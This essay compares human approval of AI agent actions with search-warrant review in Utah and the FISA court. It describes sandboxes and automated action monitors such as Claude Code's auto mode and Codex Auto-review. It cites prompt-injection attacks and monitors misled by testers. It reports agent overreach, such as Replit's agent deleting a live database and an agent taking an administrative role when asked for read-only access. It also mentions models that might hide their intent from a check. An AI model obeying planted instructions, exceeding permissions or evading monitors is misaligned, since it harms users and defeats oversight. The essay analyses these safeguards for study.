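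Researchers can test deterrence more cleanly on agents than on the police. They could give many copies of an agent the same tasks, tell half the copies that a person will review each action, and count the harmful actions each group attempts. If the counts don't differ, the prospect of review is not deterring that agent, and any protection during the task has to come from the reviewer's refusals.

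### An account given in advance

The legal scholar William Stuntz defended warrants on different grounds in *Warrants and Fourth Amendment Remedies* (1991). Once the police have found drugs in a house, an officer who had only a hunch can claim to have had better reasons, and a judge who knows about the drugs may find it hard to believe that the search was unreasonable. A warrant avoids both problems because the officer has to write the affidavit, and the magistrate has to rule on it, before anyone knows what the search will find.

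The affidavit is useful even if the magistrate barely reads it, because a court can later compare it with what the officer says at trial. Van Duizend and colleagues agreed that a record made before the search allows a more objective evaluation afterwards. In their sample, defendants asked a court to exclude evidence in 139 of the 347 prosecutions that followed a search under a warrant, and succeeded in 17. Like a low refusal rate, this low success rate could mean either that the affidavits were sound or that the courts were lenient.

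An account can also be false from the start, as the search warrant affidavit in the Breonna Taylor case was. Cook (2022), in *Something Rots in Law Enforcement and It's the Search Warrant*, calls it stale, vague and perjurious. Having to write the affidavit before the search stopped the police from adding reasons to it later, but did not ensure that it was true.

With agents, software can provide this benefit without a human reviewer. It can log each command and the agent's stated reason before the command runs, and keep the log where the agent cannot change it. The log covers every action, whereas permission prompts cover only some. Neither a log nor a reviewer who approves everything prevents harm by itself, and such a reviewer adds to the record only that a particular person approved the action.

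### Who answers for an approval

Holding a named person responsible could still be valuable if it makes them take more care. In Aghion and Tirole's model, reviewers check more when they bear the loss from a bad action. Being held responsible makes them bear some of that loss.

Warrants show that approval can have the opposite effect. A court may admit evidence obtained under an invalid warrant if the officers relied on it in good faith, so the judge's signature helps protect their case. The judge is immune from claims for damages. Bar-Gill and Friedman mention that officers may apply for a warrant they expect the judge to refuse, so that the judge will take the blame if the suspect later commits a crime.

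When a machine is involved in a failure, the blame may fall on a person who had limited control over what happened. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the person protects the technological system by taking the blame.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to accounts that leave out the designers, managers and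 regulators.

A user can end up in the same position. Suppose an agent asks to "remove temporary files" and the command also deletes a customer database. The developer can cite the user's logged approval, even though the developer designed the prompt that left out the database. Threatening the user with blame would not have helped, because even a careful reading of the prompt would not have revealed the omission. Blaming the user would also give the developer less reason to improve the prompt.

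Holding an accountant responsible for approving a payment makes more sense when the accountant has the invoice and the contract at hand, has enough time to compare them, and can refuse without penalty. An employer who wants to hold someone supervising agents responsible in the same way has to provide the same conditions, which is hardly possible if that person must answer hundreds of prompts a day.

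## The view that people should approve less and limits should do more

The simplest way to give reviewers time to check a request is to send them fewer requests. Most of an agent's actions could do little damage, so some developers let those go ahead without approval and put limits on the agent instead. Anthropic calls this containment, which it describes as supervising what an agent is able to do instead of what it does. Sandboxes, standing rules, approval of whole plans and automatic checks can each replace part of the reviewer's work, and most products combine them.

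### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write inside the project's folder and denies them network access by default. The operating system enforces these limits, so a command that tries to write elsewhere fails, even if the agent described it as harmless. The user has to approve only actions that need to go beyond these limits. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, according to InfoQ (2026).

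Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. Suppose an attacker plants instructions on a web page telling an agent to upload the user's passwords, a trick known as prompt injection. If the agent reads the page and obeys, the sandbox's network limits block the upload. But if the agent could change any file on the machine, it could escape the sandbox and upload the passwords anyway. Keeping passwords out of the sandbox is safer still. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's point that an agent cannot leak credentials that never enter the sandbox, whether the cause is the user, an attacker or the model.

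Sandboxes do not prevent harm inside their limits. An agent can still wreck the project it is working on, and version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, cannot restore work that the user never saved to it. Someone also has to set the limits correctly. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that let the agent write to live systems during development work.

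*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends several nested limits, including caps on spending. If an agent books travel with a card that has a $500 limit, it cannot lose more than $500 even if nobody reads its approval requests.

### Standing rules and plans

When OpenAI's staff use Codex, its programming agent, standing rules allow expected internet addresses, block others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who forbid commands that delete a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set up Claude Code so that it does not automatically approve messages to other people.

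A rule can easily allow more than its author intended. The *Auto-review* page of OpenAI's Codex documentation recommends allowing precise commands such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, over broad ones such as `python`. Allowing `python` lets the agent run almost any program, including one it has just written. But *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had allowed every command beginning with `python`. One user had permanently allowed a command that starts another Codex session with its safeguards off.

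Rules also tend to accumulate. Every "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and Wang and colleagues found that only two of the 21 systems they examined offered any way to narrow it again.

Approving a plan lets the user judge the task as a whole. If an agent plans to copy a shop's orders to a new database, delete the old one and then test the copy, each command could look reasonable by itself, but the plan shows that the deletion comes too early. Wang and colleagues suggest that software could also look for ambiguities in the task at this stage, while the user is still thinking about it. They cite research in which agents that could ask for clarification did up to 74% better than agents that could not.

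The 39% rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people read them, but it does not show that they catch dangers, since a user may reject a safe plan for using the wrong design. A plan also cannot cover everything that might happen. If the copy fails halfway, the agent may improvise in ways the user has not approved, so something still has to check individual actions.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

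Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a preview. The announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, advised people to keep using it in isolated environments. Five months later Anthropic began making it the default. An action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's standing rules and a built-in list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file search. It ignores rules that would allow the agent to run any code, such as one for all `python` commands.
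2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Almost everything else, including typed commands and web requests, goes to a second AI model. This first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
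5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without circumventing the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In automated runs, where there is nobody to ask, it stops.

Auto mode's check deliberately ignores the agent's account of its actions, whereas a magistrate depends on the officer's account of the facts. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. This keeps the agent's explanations from justifying a bad action and planted instructions from reaching the check. A separate program scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspected attacks. In Anthropic's tests, adding the omitted material made the check worse at catching overreach.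 Removing the user's messages too produced the fewest misses, but the check then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Because so much is left out, the check lacks some facts it needs. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the check cannot determine whether the agent looked up that number or invented it. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts. It now gives the check the state of the user's files before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, and indicates whether the destination is public or private before the agent uploads code.

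The check has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or credentials, or bypass safeguards on shared systems. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the check blocked it. A clear request from the user can permit some actions that the rules would otherwise block, but a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as one. The check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

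Anthropic measured the original version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases of overreach:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage prevents most unnecessary blocks but lets more overreach through. It also raises *d′*, which measures how well the system distinguishes overreach from acceptable actions, from about 2.9 to 3.6, so it does more than raise the threshold for blocking. The 17% is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An employee refused each of these actions or someone flagged it later, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

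In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the check's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

### How Auto-review in Codex compares

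OpenAI's Codex starts with a stricter boundary. Its network access is off by default, and it can typically write only to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex works freely inside this sandbox. With Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a separate agent decides in place of the user when Codex asks to do something outside it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests.

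| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the check | Read-only tools, edits inside the project, actions under narrow standing rules | Everything that the sandbox and standing rules allow |
| What the check sees | The user's messages, the agent's actions, some facts about the code and its destination | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, its actions and their results |
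| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, while working on one user message |
| At the limit | Returns to manual approval | Interrupts the agent's work with a warning |

Auto-review can also look up missing facts, though OpenAI says it rarely does. Its wider view should help in cases like job 123, but also exposes it to planted text and to the agent's own version of events. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that exact action. Auto-review checks the retry too, and can still refuse it if OpenAI's or the company's policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

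In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreach and 99.3% of three kinds of prompt injection. These figures can't be compared with Anthropic's because the two companies used different cases.

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review on the same attacks, in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic, no attacks succeeded against its three latest models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode helps. It provides more evidence about Auto-review, which cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%, from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a newer version shortly before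 Anthropic published these results, and its performance may differ.

### When ten reviews stop more than three hundred

Both products usually return a blocked action to the agent, and the user may never see it. Other designs send risky actions to a person. Before auto mode, an engineer at Nuro built a prototype in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of them all, and passed sensitive ones to a human reviewer. Software projects use the same idea for code changes. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that can approve changes by maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It is modelled on a system at Meta that automatically accepts low-risk changes.

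Let *r* be the share of harmful actions that such a filter passes on to a person, and let *c* be the person's catch rate for those actions. The share of all harmful actions that the person stops is

*r* × *c*

The filter lets a share 1 − *r* of harmful actions go ahead unseen, and the person mistakenly approves a share *r*(1 − *c*).

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day for 100 days, and one action each day is harmful. The reviewer catches 10% of harmful actions when reviewing all 300, and 70% when reviewing only ten.

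| Hypothetical arrangement | Reviews per day | *r* | *c* | Harmful actions stopped (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 300 | 1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Good filter | 10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 56 |
| Weak filter | 10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 7 |

With the good filter, ten careful reviews stop more than five times as many harmful actions as three hundred careless reviews. With the weak filter, they stop fewer, because nine out of ten harmful actions never reach the reviewer. The filter has to pass on more than 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%, of harmful actions to improve on careless review of everything. A filter that chose ten actions at random would pass on only about 3%.

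A good filter also makes harmful requests a larger share of what the person sees. About 0.3% of requests are harmful when the person sees everything, compared with 1% after the weak filter and 8% after the good one. People miss more when targets are rare, so *c* would probably be lower with the weak filter than the table assumes.

The example depends on a large rise in *c*. Turan's simulation also assumed that reviewers do better with fewer requests, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. At that catch rate, reviewers with the good filter would stop about 14 actions out of 100, barely more than if they were asked about everything. Fewer requests give people the chance to review carefully, but they may still approve out of habit or not understand the command.

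If the filter also blocks a share *b* of harmful actions by itself, the total share stopped is *b* + *r* × *c*. Auto mode relies almost entirely on *b*. Suppose it blocks 83% of overreach and a user then reviews everything it allowed, with a catch rate of 10%. The user would stop a tenth of the remaining 17%, raising the total to only 84.7%. All these calculations count every harmful action equally, so a filter with a high *r* could still be bad if the few actions it misses include deleting a customer database.

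### Objections to automatic checks

Automatic checks also make mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Wang and colleagues argue that better models will not remove the need for people, because the user's messages don't always make clear what the user wants. No model can tell from "free up some space" whether the user still wants a folder of old recordings. They also see a circular dependency in using one language model to guard another, because an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the guard in the same way. Trębacz and colleagues confirm that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They add that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful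 request look innocent or do the harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

Wang and colleagues also argued for human participation on the grounds that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 systems used a model to judge actions against the user's intent. That evidence is already out of date, because Claude Code now uses a model this way by default.

The companies that make these checks also gain from interrupting users less. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic adds that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic ran or commissioned the tests that favour its product, and the main comparison was with people who click through prompts, who are easier to outperform than careful reviewers. But it published the 17% miss rate and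 acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Apollo kept some of its attacks secret from Anthropic, so the company could not tune the check to them.

A third problem is that nobody may notice when a check wrongly allows an action. A user who carelessly approves a command has at least had the chance to see it. In auto mode no prompt appears, so the user may not learn of the mistake until it has done damage. Wang and colleagues point out that people cannot judge how far to trust a safeguard they never see. The software company Gusto found a block in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, which Vorwerck offers as evidence that the check is effective. But counting blocks doesn't show how many harmful actions the check allowed. Its mistakes may also spread further than a human reviewer's, because a trick that gets past the check in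 one session may work in thousands of others.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, normally uses auto mode but switches it off for work on live systems and verifies each action by hand. He told Vorwerck that he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. He therefore has few actions to review and a good reason to take each one seriously, but he must recognise dangerous work before it starts and remember to switch modes.

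## Do reviewers read what they approve? Search warrants

Police in Utah apply for search warrants through a computer system that logs when a judge opens each application and when the judge decides. Researchers have compared the time between the two with the length of the application to estimate how much of it the judge read.

### What the judge has to decide

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution allows a search warrant only if an officer shows probable cause under oath and describes the place to search and the things to seize. Probable cause means facts that would lead a reasonable, prudent person to believe that a crime took place and that the police will find evidence of it in the place they want to search. The Supreme Court calls probable cause a "fluid concept" and has declined to reduce it to fixed rules.

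Judges disagree about how much certainty probable cause requires. In a 1982 survey, 166 judges put the figure at about 45% on average, but their answers ranged from 10% to 90%. In a 2016 survey of 124 judges, the average was about 50%. The standard is fairly low, so officers who know it should be able to meet it most of the time. A warrant must also be no broader than the facts justify. If the police have grounds to look only for a large stolen television, the judge should not let them search small drawers.

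In Utah, an officer applying for a warrant picks a template, describes their qualifications and the facts of the case, and lists what they want to search and seize. A prosecutor sometimes checks the affidavit first. The system then alerts the judge on call, who hears only the officer's side. James Blanch, a judge in Salt Lake City's district, described the job in The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes*. During a week on call, he changes his ringtone to something like an air raid siren so he doesn't sleep through a request. He clicks a green thumbs-up to approve an application or a red thumbs-down to refuse it, and can send the officer comments. Some requests are urgent. For example, a drunk driver's blood alcohol falls while the police wait.

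### How long judges took

*Unwarranted Warrants?*, by Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley, covers 33,465 warrant applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges reviewed them. The system recorded, to the second, when the officer submitted each application, when the judge first opened it and decided on it, and when the police served the warrant.

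Judges approved 89.9% of first submissions and denied 6.2%, and officers withdrew the rest. The study's main figure, over 93% approved at the first attempt, excludes the withdrawn applications. Officers could correct an application and submit it again, and one tried 17 times. Judges eventually approved over 98% of applications, or 97% if the withdrawn ones count as failures.

These are the review times, in minutes and seconds:

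| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 14:23 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 108:48 |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 64:29 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 22:45 |

Half of all reviews took about three minutes or less, and one in ten took less than a minute. If the clock worked properly, judges spent no longer than this reading, because the recorded times also include any interruptions and time spent editing the warrant.

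Denials took more than twice as long as approvals, even though a judge can refuse as soon as one requirement is missing and must check all of them to approve. The researchers infer that judges open an application expecting to approve it and slow down if something looks wrong. Some of the extra time may have gone into writing the reason for the refusal, which the system also timed. Either way, judges looked closely enough to find fault with some applications.

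### How much they could have read

The average adult reads nonfiction silently at about 238 words a minute. Judges are probably faster with legal documents, so the researchers tested speeds from 350 to 650 words a minute. At the highest speed, a 1,300-word affidavit takes two minutes to read. A judge who approved it in one minute must have skimmed it or skipped part of it. The researchers therefore concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the affidavits they approved.

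The median affidavit had 979 words and the median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds. These medians suggest that a reviewer would have to read about 350 words a minute to finish the affidavit in that time, which would leave no time to think.

A judge who reads everything should also spend longer on longer documents, but length accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in review time (a correlation of 0.069). De Figueiredo says in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* that this suggests "a perfunctory reading".

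The correlation probably understates the relationship, because a few applications that judges left open for hours can hide a pattern among the rest. After adjusting for other differences between warrants and judges, the researchers found that every 600 extra words added about a minute to the review. But people scan a text for particular words at roughly 600 words a minute.

Judges and academics who saw early results suggested several innocent explanations. Affidavits for drink-driving blood tests are short and nearly identical. Officers investigating a group of suspects may submit the same facts several times. A judge who has already refused an application may need to check only the part that the officer has corrected. The researchers removed each of these groups in turn:

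| Approved applications included | Number | Median review time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29,809 | 2:50 |
| Drink-driving only | 6,256 | 1:58 |
| All except drink-driving | 23,553 | 3:11 |
| Only those without a close match elsewhere in the data | 15,967 | 2:38 |
| First submissions only | 27,637 | 2:53 |

None of this changed the result much. Applications that resembled no others even went through slightly faster, partly because they tended to be shorter.

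Judges also said that they skip the standard passages, and the evidence supports this explanation better. The researchers used a language model to pick out the facts of each case, which cut the median length from 979 words to 465. An ordinary reader would need just under two minutes to read that much, and well over half of the approvals took longer, so a typical judge had time to read the facts of a typical case once.

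However, judges spent hardly any more time on long accounts of the facts than on short ones, with a correlation of 0.066 between length and review time. Many judges with a complicated case must have skipped some of its facts. The researchers could not rule out that these judges stopped once they had read enough to find probable cause. But a fact near the end can undermine one near the beginning, and a judge who stops early may approve a search for ten items when the affidavit justifies only three.

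### Judges in the same district

About half of the judges had a median review time of three minutes or less. Twenty had a median of two minutes or less, and a few approved half of their warrants within about a minute. In the most extreme cases, a judge took nine or ten times as long as the fastest colleague in the same district. Some difference is reasonable when judges disagree about what probable cause requires, but such disagreement would not explain how a judge could read a thousand words in a minute.

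Approval rates varied too. Some judges approved nearly every application, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. Most judges refused at least 4% or 5%, so the researchers suspect that those who refused none were treating review as a formality.

This comparison is less reliable than the one for review times. According to the appendix to *Unwarranted Warrants?*, the researchers had the judge's name only for approved warrants. They attributed each denial to whoever seemed to be on call, and left out two districts where they could not reconstruct the shifts. If a judge refused an application while standing in for a colleague, they counted the refusal as the colleague's. A judge who often stood in could therefore appear to approve everything. If officers held weak applications back for a lenient judge, strict judges would look more lenient than they were.

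### What they missed

Fast review matters less if judges still catch bad applications. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved applications and found several with little or no basis for probable cause. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and wanted DNA swabs from two people in the car. They may have hoped to match the DNA to traces on the gun, but the affidavit did not say so. In another, an officer had traced child pornography to one person's internet connection and got permission to search everyone who lived at the address.

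They also read 40 of the 1,863 applications that judges had approved within a minute, leaving out drink-driving cases and resubmissions. These affidavits were about as long as the rest. One contained nearly 2,700 words justifying a night-time raid without knocking, and a judge approved it in 46 seconds. To read it all in that time, the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute.

Another judge took 39 seconds to approve the seizure of "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The officer had apparently typed the phone's description into the box meant for the premises, and the judge seems to have let the system copy the officer's entries into the warrant. The warrant named no owner and no address, so as written it covered any phone that matched the description. The researchers thought the mistake was probably harmless in practice, but a careful reader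 would have noticed it.

These examples show that bad applications got through, but not how many the judges stopped. Utah's agencies delete denied affidavits within weeks or months, so the researchers could not check whether judges had refused the right ones. Without that information, nobody can calculate what share of bad applications judges refuse or what share of good ones they refuse by mistake.

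The researchers stop short of calling the process rubber stamping, because judges do refuse some applications and some refuse more often than others. Neither fact rules out rubber stamping under the strict definition, since judges who refused at random, each at a different rate, would produce the same pattern. But it would be strange for a judge to refuse at random, and that would not explain why denials take longer. More likely, judges catch the obvious failures and miss problems that take more than a quick look to find.

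### Whether review used to be slower

Warrant reviews in an older study were slightly shorter than those in Utah nearly forty years later, which is not what we would expect if review had decayed over the decades. Van Duizend and colleagues, whose full study appeared in 1985, observed 84 proceedings in one US city in which officers presented applications to magistrates. The median review took 2 minutes 12 seconds and the mean 2 minutes 48 seconds. The magistrates refused seven applications, or 8%. Utah's judges refused 6.4% of the first submissions they decided, but with only 84 cases in the older study, the difference in refusal rates is too small to mean much.

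The two settings differed in that the older reviews took place face to face, so the magistrate could ask the officer a question and have the answer added to the affidavit on the spot. The presence of a researcher may also have made magistrates more careful than usual. Even so, the comparison doesn't support the idea that warrant review was once thorough and then declined. As early as 1965, the legal scholars Wayne LaFave and Frank Remington called judges' involvement in police work "often perfunctory".

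Van Duizend and colleagues saw other signs of hasty reading. When magistrates did question an officer, they often asked for something that was already in the affidavit. Police had developed standard paragraphs containing what the researchers called the "magic words", including statements that an anonymous informant was reliable. One magistrate said it was still necessary to read these paragraphs because the typist occasionally left something out. This magistrate was checking that the required statements were present, which is much quicker than considering whether they are true.

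Individual judges may still become less careful. In Utah, reviews were about 13 seconds shorter for each additional year a judge had served. Experience could make judges more efficient, repetition could make them less attentive, or senior judges might choose shifts with simpler applications. The figure comes from comparing judges with different amounts of experience, so it does not show that any particular judge sped up. In the full data, longer-serving judges also did not appear more likely to approve an application. A better test would follow the same judges as their workload grew, and Utah's workload rose from about 27 applications a day in 2017 to 37 in 2019.

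### The Utah judiciary's reply

Utah's court system disputed the study in an April 2026 statement, reported in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). It said it had told the researchers about inaccuracies in the data and problems with their methods almost a year before publication, and that they chose not to make the corrections it suggested. According to its own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

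KSL NewsRadio contrasts this with an "average" of three minutes in the study, but three minutes is the median. Suppose a judge spends three minutes on each of nine applications, then opens a tenth, is called into a hearing, and approves it 93 minutes after opening it. The ten times total 120 minutes, so the mean is 12 minutes, but the median is still three.

A few very long reviews inflated the mean in the Utah data. The longest lasted 126 days, presumably because someone had forgotten about the application. Removing 17 reviews of more than 60 hours each reduced the study's mean from 22 minutes 45 seconds to 9 minutes 3 seconds. The judiciary's figure of 12 minutes falls between these two means, so it is compatible with a median of three minutes.

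Figures The Salt Lake Tribune reported in 2018 follow the same pattern. They covered nearly 9,400 warrants that judges approved in the year from April 2017. The mean review took about eight minutes, but judges approved nearly 60% of the warrants in less than three. The Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank, obtained the data through a public-records request. The data come from the same computer system as the study's and cover part of the same period, so any fault in the system's clock would affect both.

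The recorded review times could be too short. Some judges said the software had logged them out in the middle of a review, and the clock may have restarted when they logged back in. The researchers looked for evidence of this and found none, but they admit that the version of the data they received would probably not have shown it.

Judges' own impressions cannot settle how long reviews take. Blanch may be right that he usually spends five to ten minutes on an application, as he told The Salt Lake Tribune. But the magistrates who spoke to Van Duizend and colleagues estimated that reviews took three to ten minutes, while the reviews the researchers timed averaged less than three. The judiciary could more usefully publish the median from its own data and list the errors it says it found.

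Even perfect timing data would not show how long a review ought to take or how many applications should be rejected. The legal scholar Máximo Langer, reviewing the study for Jotwell, notes that it acknowledges this gap, but he still finds its concerns persuasive. The concern is strongest for the long affidavits that judges approved in seconds, because those reviews would be inadequate by any plausible standard.

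### The check after the search

Later challenges in court could catch mistakes that a quick first review missed, but they seem to be rare. Rick Schwermer, Utah's court administrator in 2018, pointed out that once a case reaches court, a defence lawyer can challenge the warrant by filing a motion to suppress, which asks the court to exclude what the police found. Several judges told him they had never seen such a challenge, and Blanch had seen two in six years.

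*Unwarranted Warrants?* cites a 1983 study by Peter Nardulli of about 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties in Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Defendants tried to suppress physical evidence in fewer than 5% of the cases and succeeded in 0.69%, or about 50 cases. The 0.69% is a share of all cases, including those in which the police had no warrant or made no search, so it doesn't measure how many warrants were defective. At least one in eight of the motions to suppress must have succeeded. Van Duizend and colleagues found that motions succeeded in 17 cases, about 5% of those that followed a search under a warrant, and 12 of the 17 still ended in a conviction.

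Most warrants never face this test. In six of the seven cities they studied, Van Duizend and colleagues could link only 25% to 48% of the warrants that police carried out to a criminal case, though gaps in the records hid some cases. Steve Burton, who led Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, was most concerned about searches that find nothing. After such a search, the residents are never charged, so no defence lawyer asks a court to review the warrant.

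The prospect of a later check may weaken the first one. Some Virginia judges in the 1970s reasoned that a magistrate should generally issue the warrant, because the police knew the facts best and a trial judge would examine the case anyway. Van Duizend and colleagues also found people at several stages assuming that a prosecutor or another judge had already caught any problem or would catch it later. But when a defendant challenges a warrant, the court presumes it is valid, and the defendant has to show otherwise.

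## Can a reviewer check an applicant who supplies all the facts? The US surveillance court

Utah's judges could not consider facts that an officer left out of an affidavit, even if they read every word. Judges on the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court have the same problem. They normally see a draft of each application at least a week before the government wants a decision, and they often insist on changes. They still approved four applications that contained serious errors and omissions. All four were to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign.

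### Drafts and final applications

Congress created the court in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). To get an order against an individual, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, such as someone spying for another country. It must also show probable cause that the target is using, or about to use, the phone, account or place it wants to monitor. An order against a US citizen or permanent resident lasts up to 90 days, and the government can apply to renew it.

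The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), a report by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, describes how an FBI application reaches the court:

1. An FBI agent writes down the facts that justify the surveillance, and several levels of FBI supervisors and lawyers approve the request.
2. A Justice Department lawyer turns the request into a draft application, and the agent confirms that the facts are accurate.
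3. The department sends the draft to the court, which may ask questions or raise concerns.
4. The department revises the draft with the agent's help.
5. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies the final version, the attorney general or a designated official approves it, and the department files it.

The court can tell the government at the draft stage that it would not approve a request. The government can then add evidence, ask for less or give up, so a weak request may never become a final application that the court has to refuse.

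Only the government takes part in these proceedings. A later challenge is also less likely than with a search warrant, because the government seldom uses the results in court. In 2025 it gave notice in six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain FISA information, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

### Two counts of the same decisions

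In an April 2026 letter to Congress, the Department of Justice reported that the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025, eight of them with modified orders. The letter also cites the courts' administrators, who found that the court approved only 157 of 257 requests as the government first proposed them.

| Outcome in 2025 | Justice Department's count | Court administrators' count |
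|---|---|---|
| Approved as proposed | 242 | 157 |
| Approved with a modified order | 8 | 82 |
| Denied in part | Not listed | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 250 | 257 |

Both counts are right. The Justice Department records what the court did with the final application. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also includes changes that the court required at the draft stage, and it records a denial when the government drops a draft after learning that the court would refuse it.

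Suppose the FBI drafts a request to monitor someone for 90 days, but the court will allow only 60. The government changes the proposed order to 60 days, files the final application and gets its order. The Justice Department counts this as an approval without modification, while the administrators count it as a modified order. If the government gives up instead of filing, the administrators count a denial and the Justice Department counts nothing.

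The two counts of requests for business records differ in the same way. The government filed three final applications for such records in 2025. The Justice Department reports that the court modified none of them, and the administrators report that it modified all three.

The totals differ partly because the administrators' 257 requests include some for physical searches alone. Adding the four final applications of that kind brings the Justice Department's total to 254. The remaining gap of three equals the number of requests denied in full, so the government probably never filed final versions of them.

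By the administrators' count, the court changed or refused 39% of requests but refused only 1.2% outright. Counting partial approvals as approvals gives an approval rate of 98.8%, about as high as the rate for Utah's search warrants.

### Earlier years

In 2024 the government submitted 308 comparable requests, and the court decided all but one that year. It approved 228 as proposed, modified 64, denied 15 in part and denied none in full. The share that it modified or denied, in whole or in part, rose from 26% in 2024 to 39% in 2025. If review were decaying, we would expect that share to fall. But two years are too few to establish a trend, and the government's drafts may have been worse in 2025.

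For most of the court's history, the public saw only figures for final applications. The Justice Department's annual reports for 1979 to 2012 recorded about a dozen refusals out of nearly 34,000 applications. After Edward Snowden leaked documents about US surveillance in 2013, critics cited this record as evidence of rubber stamping.

In letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee that year, Judge Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, responded that the figures left out requests the government had changed or abandoned before filing a final application. The court had begun to keep its own count. From July to September 2013, its questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters.

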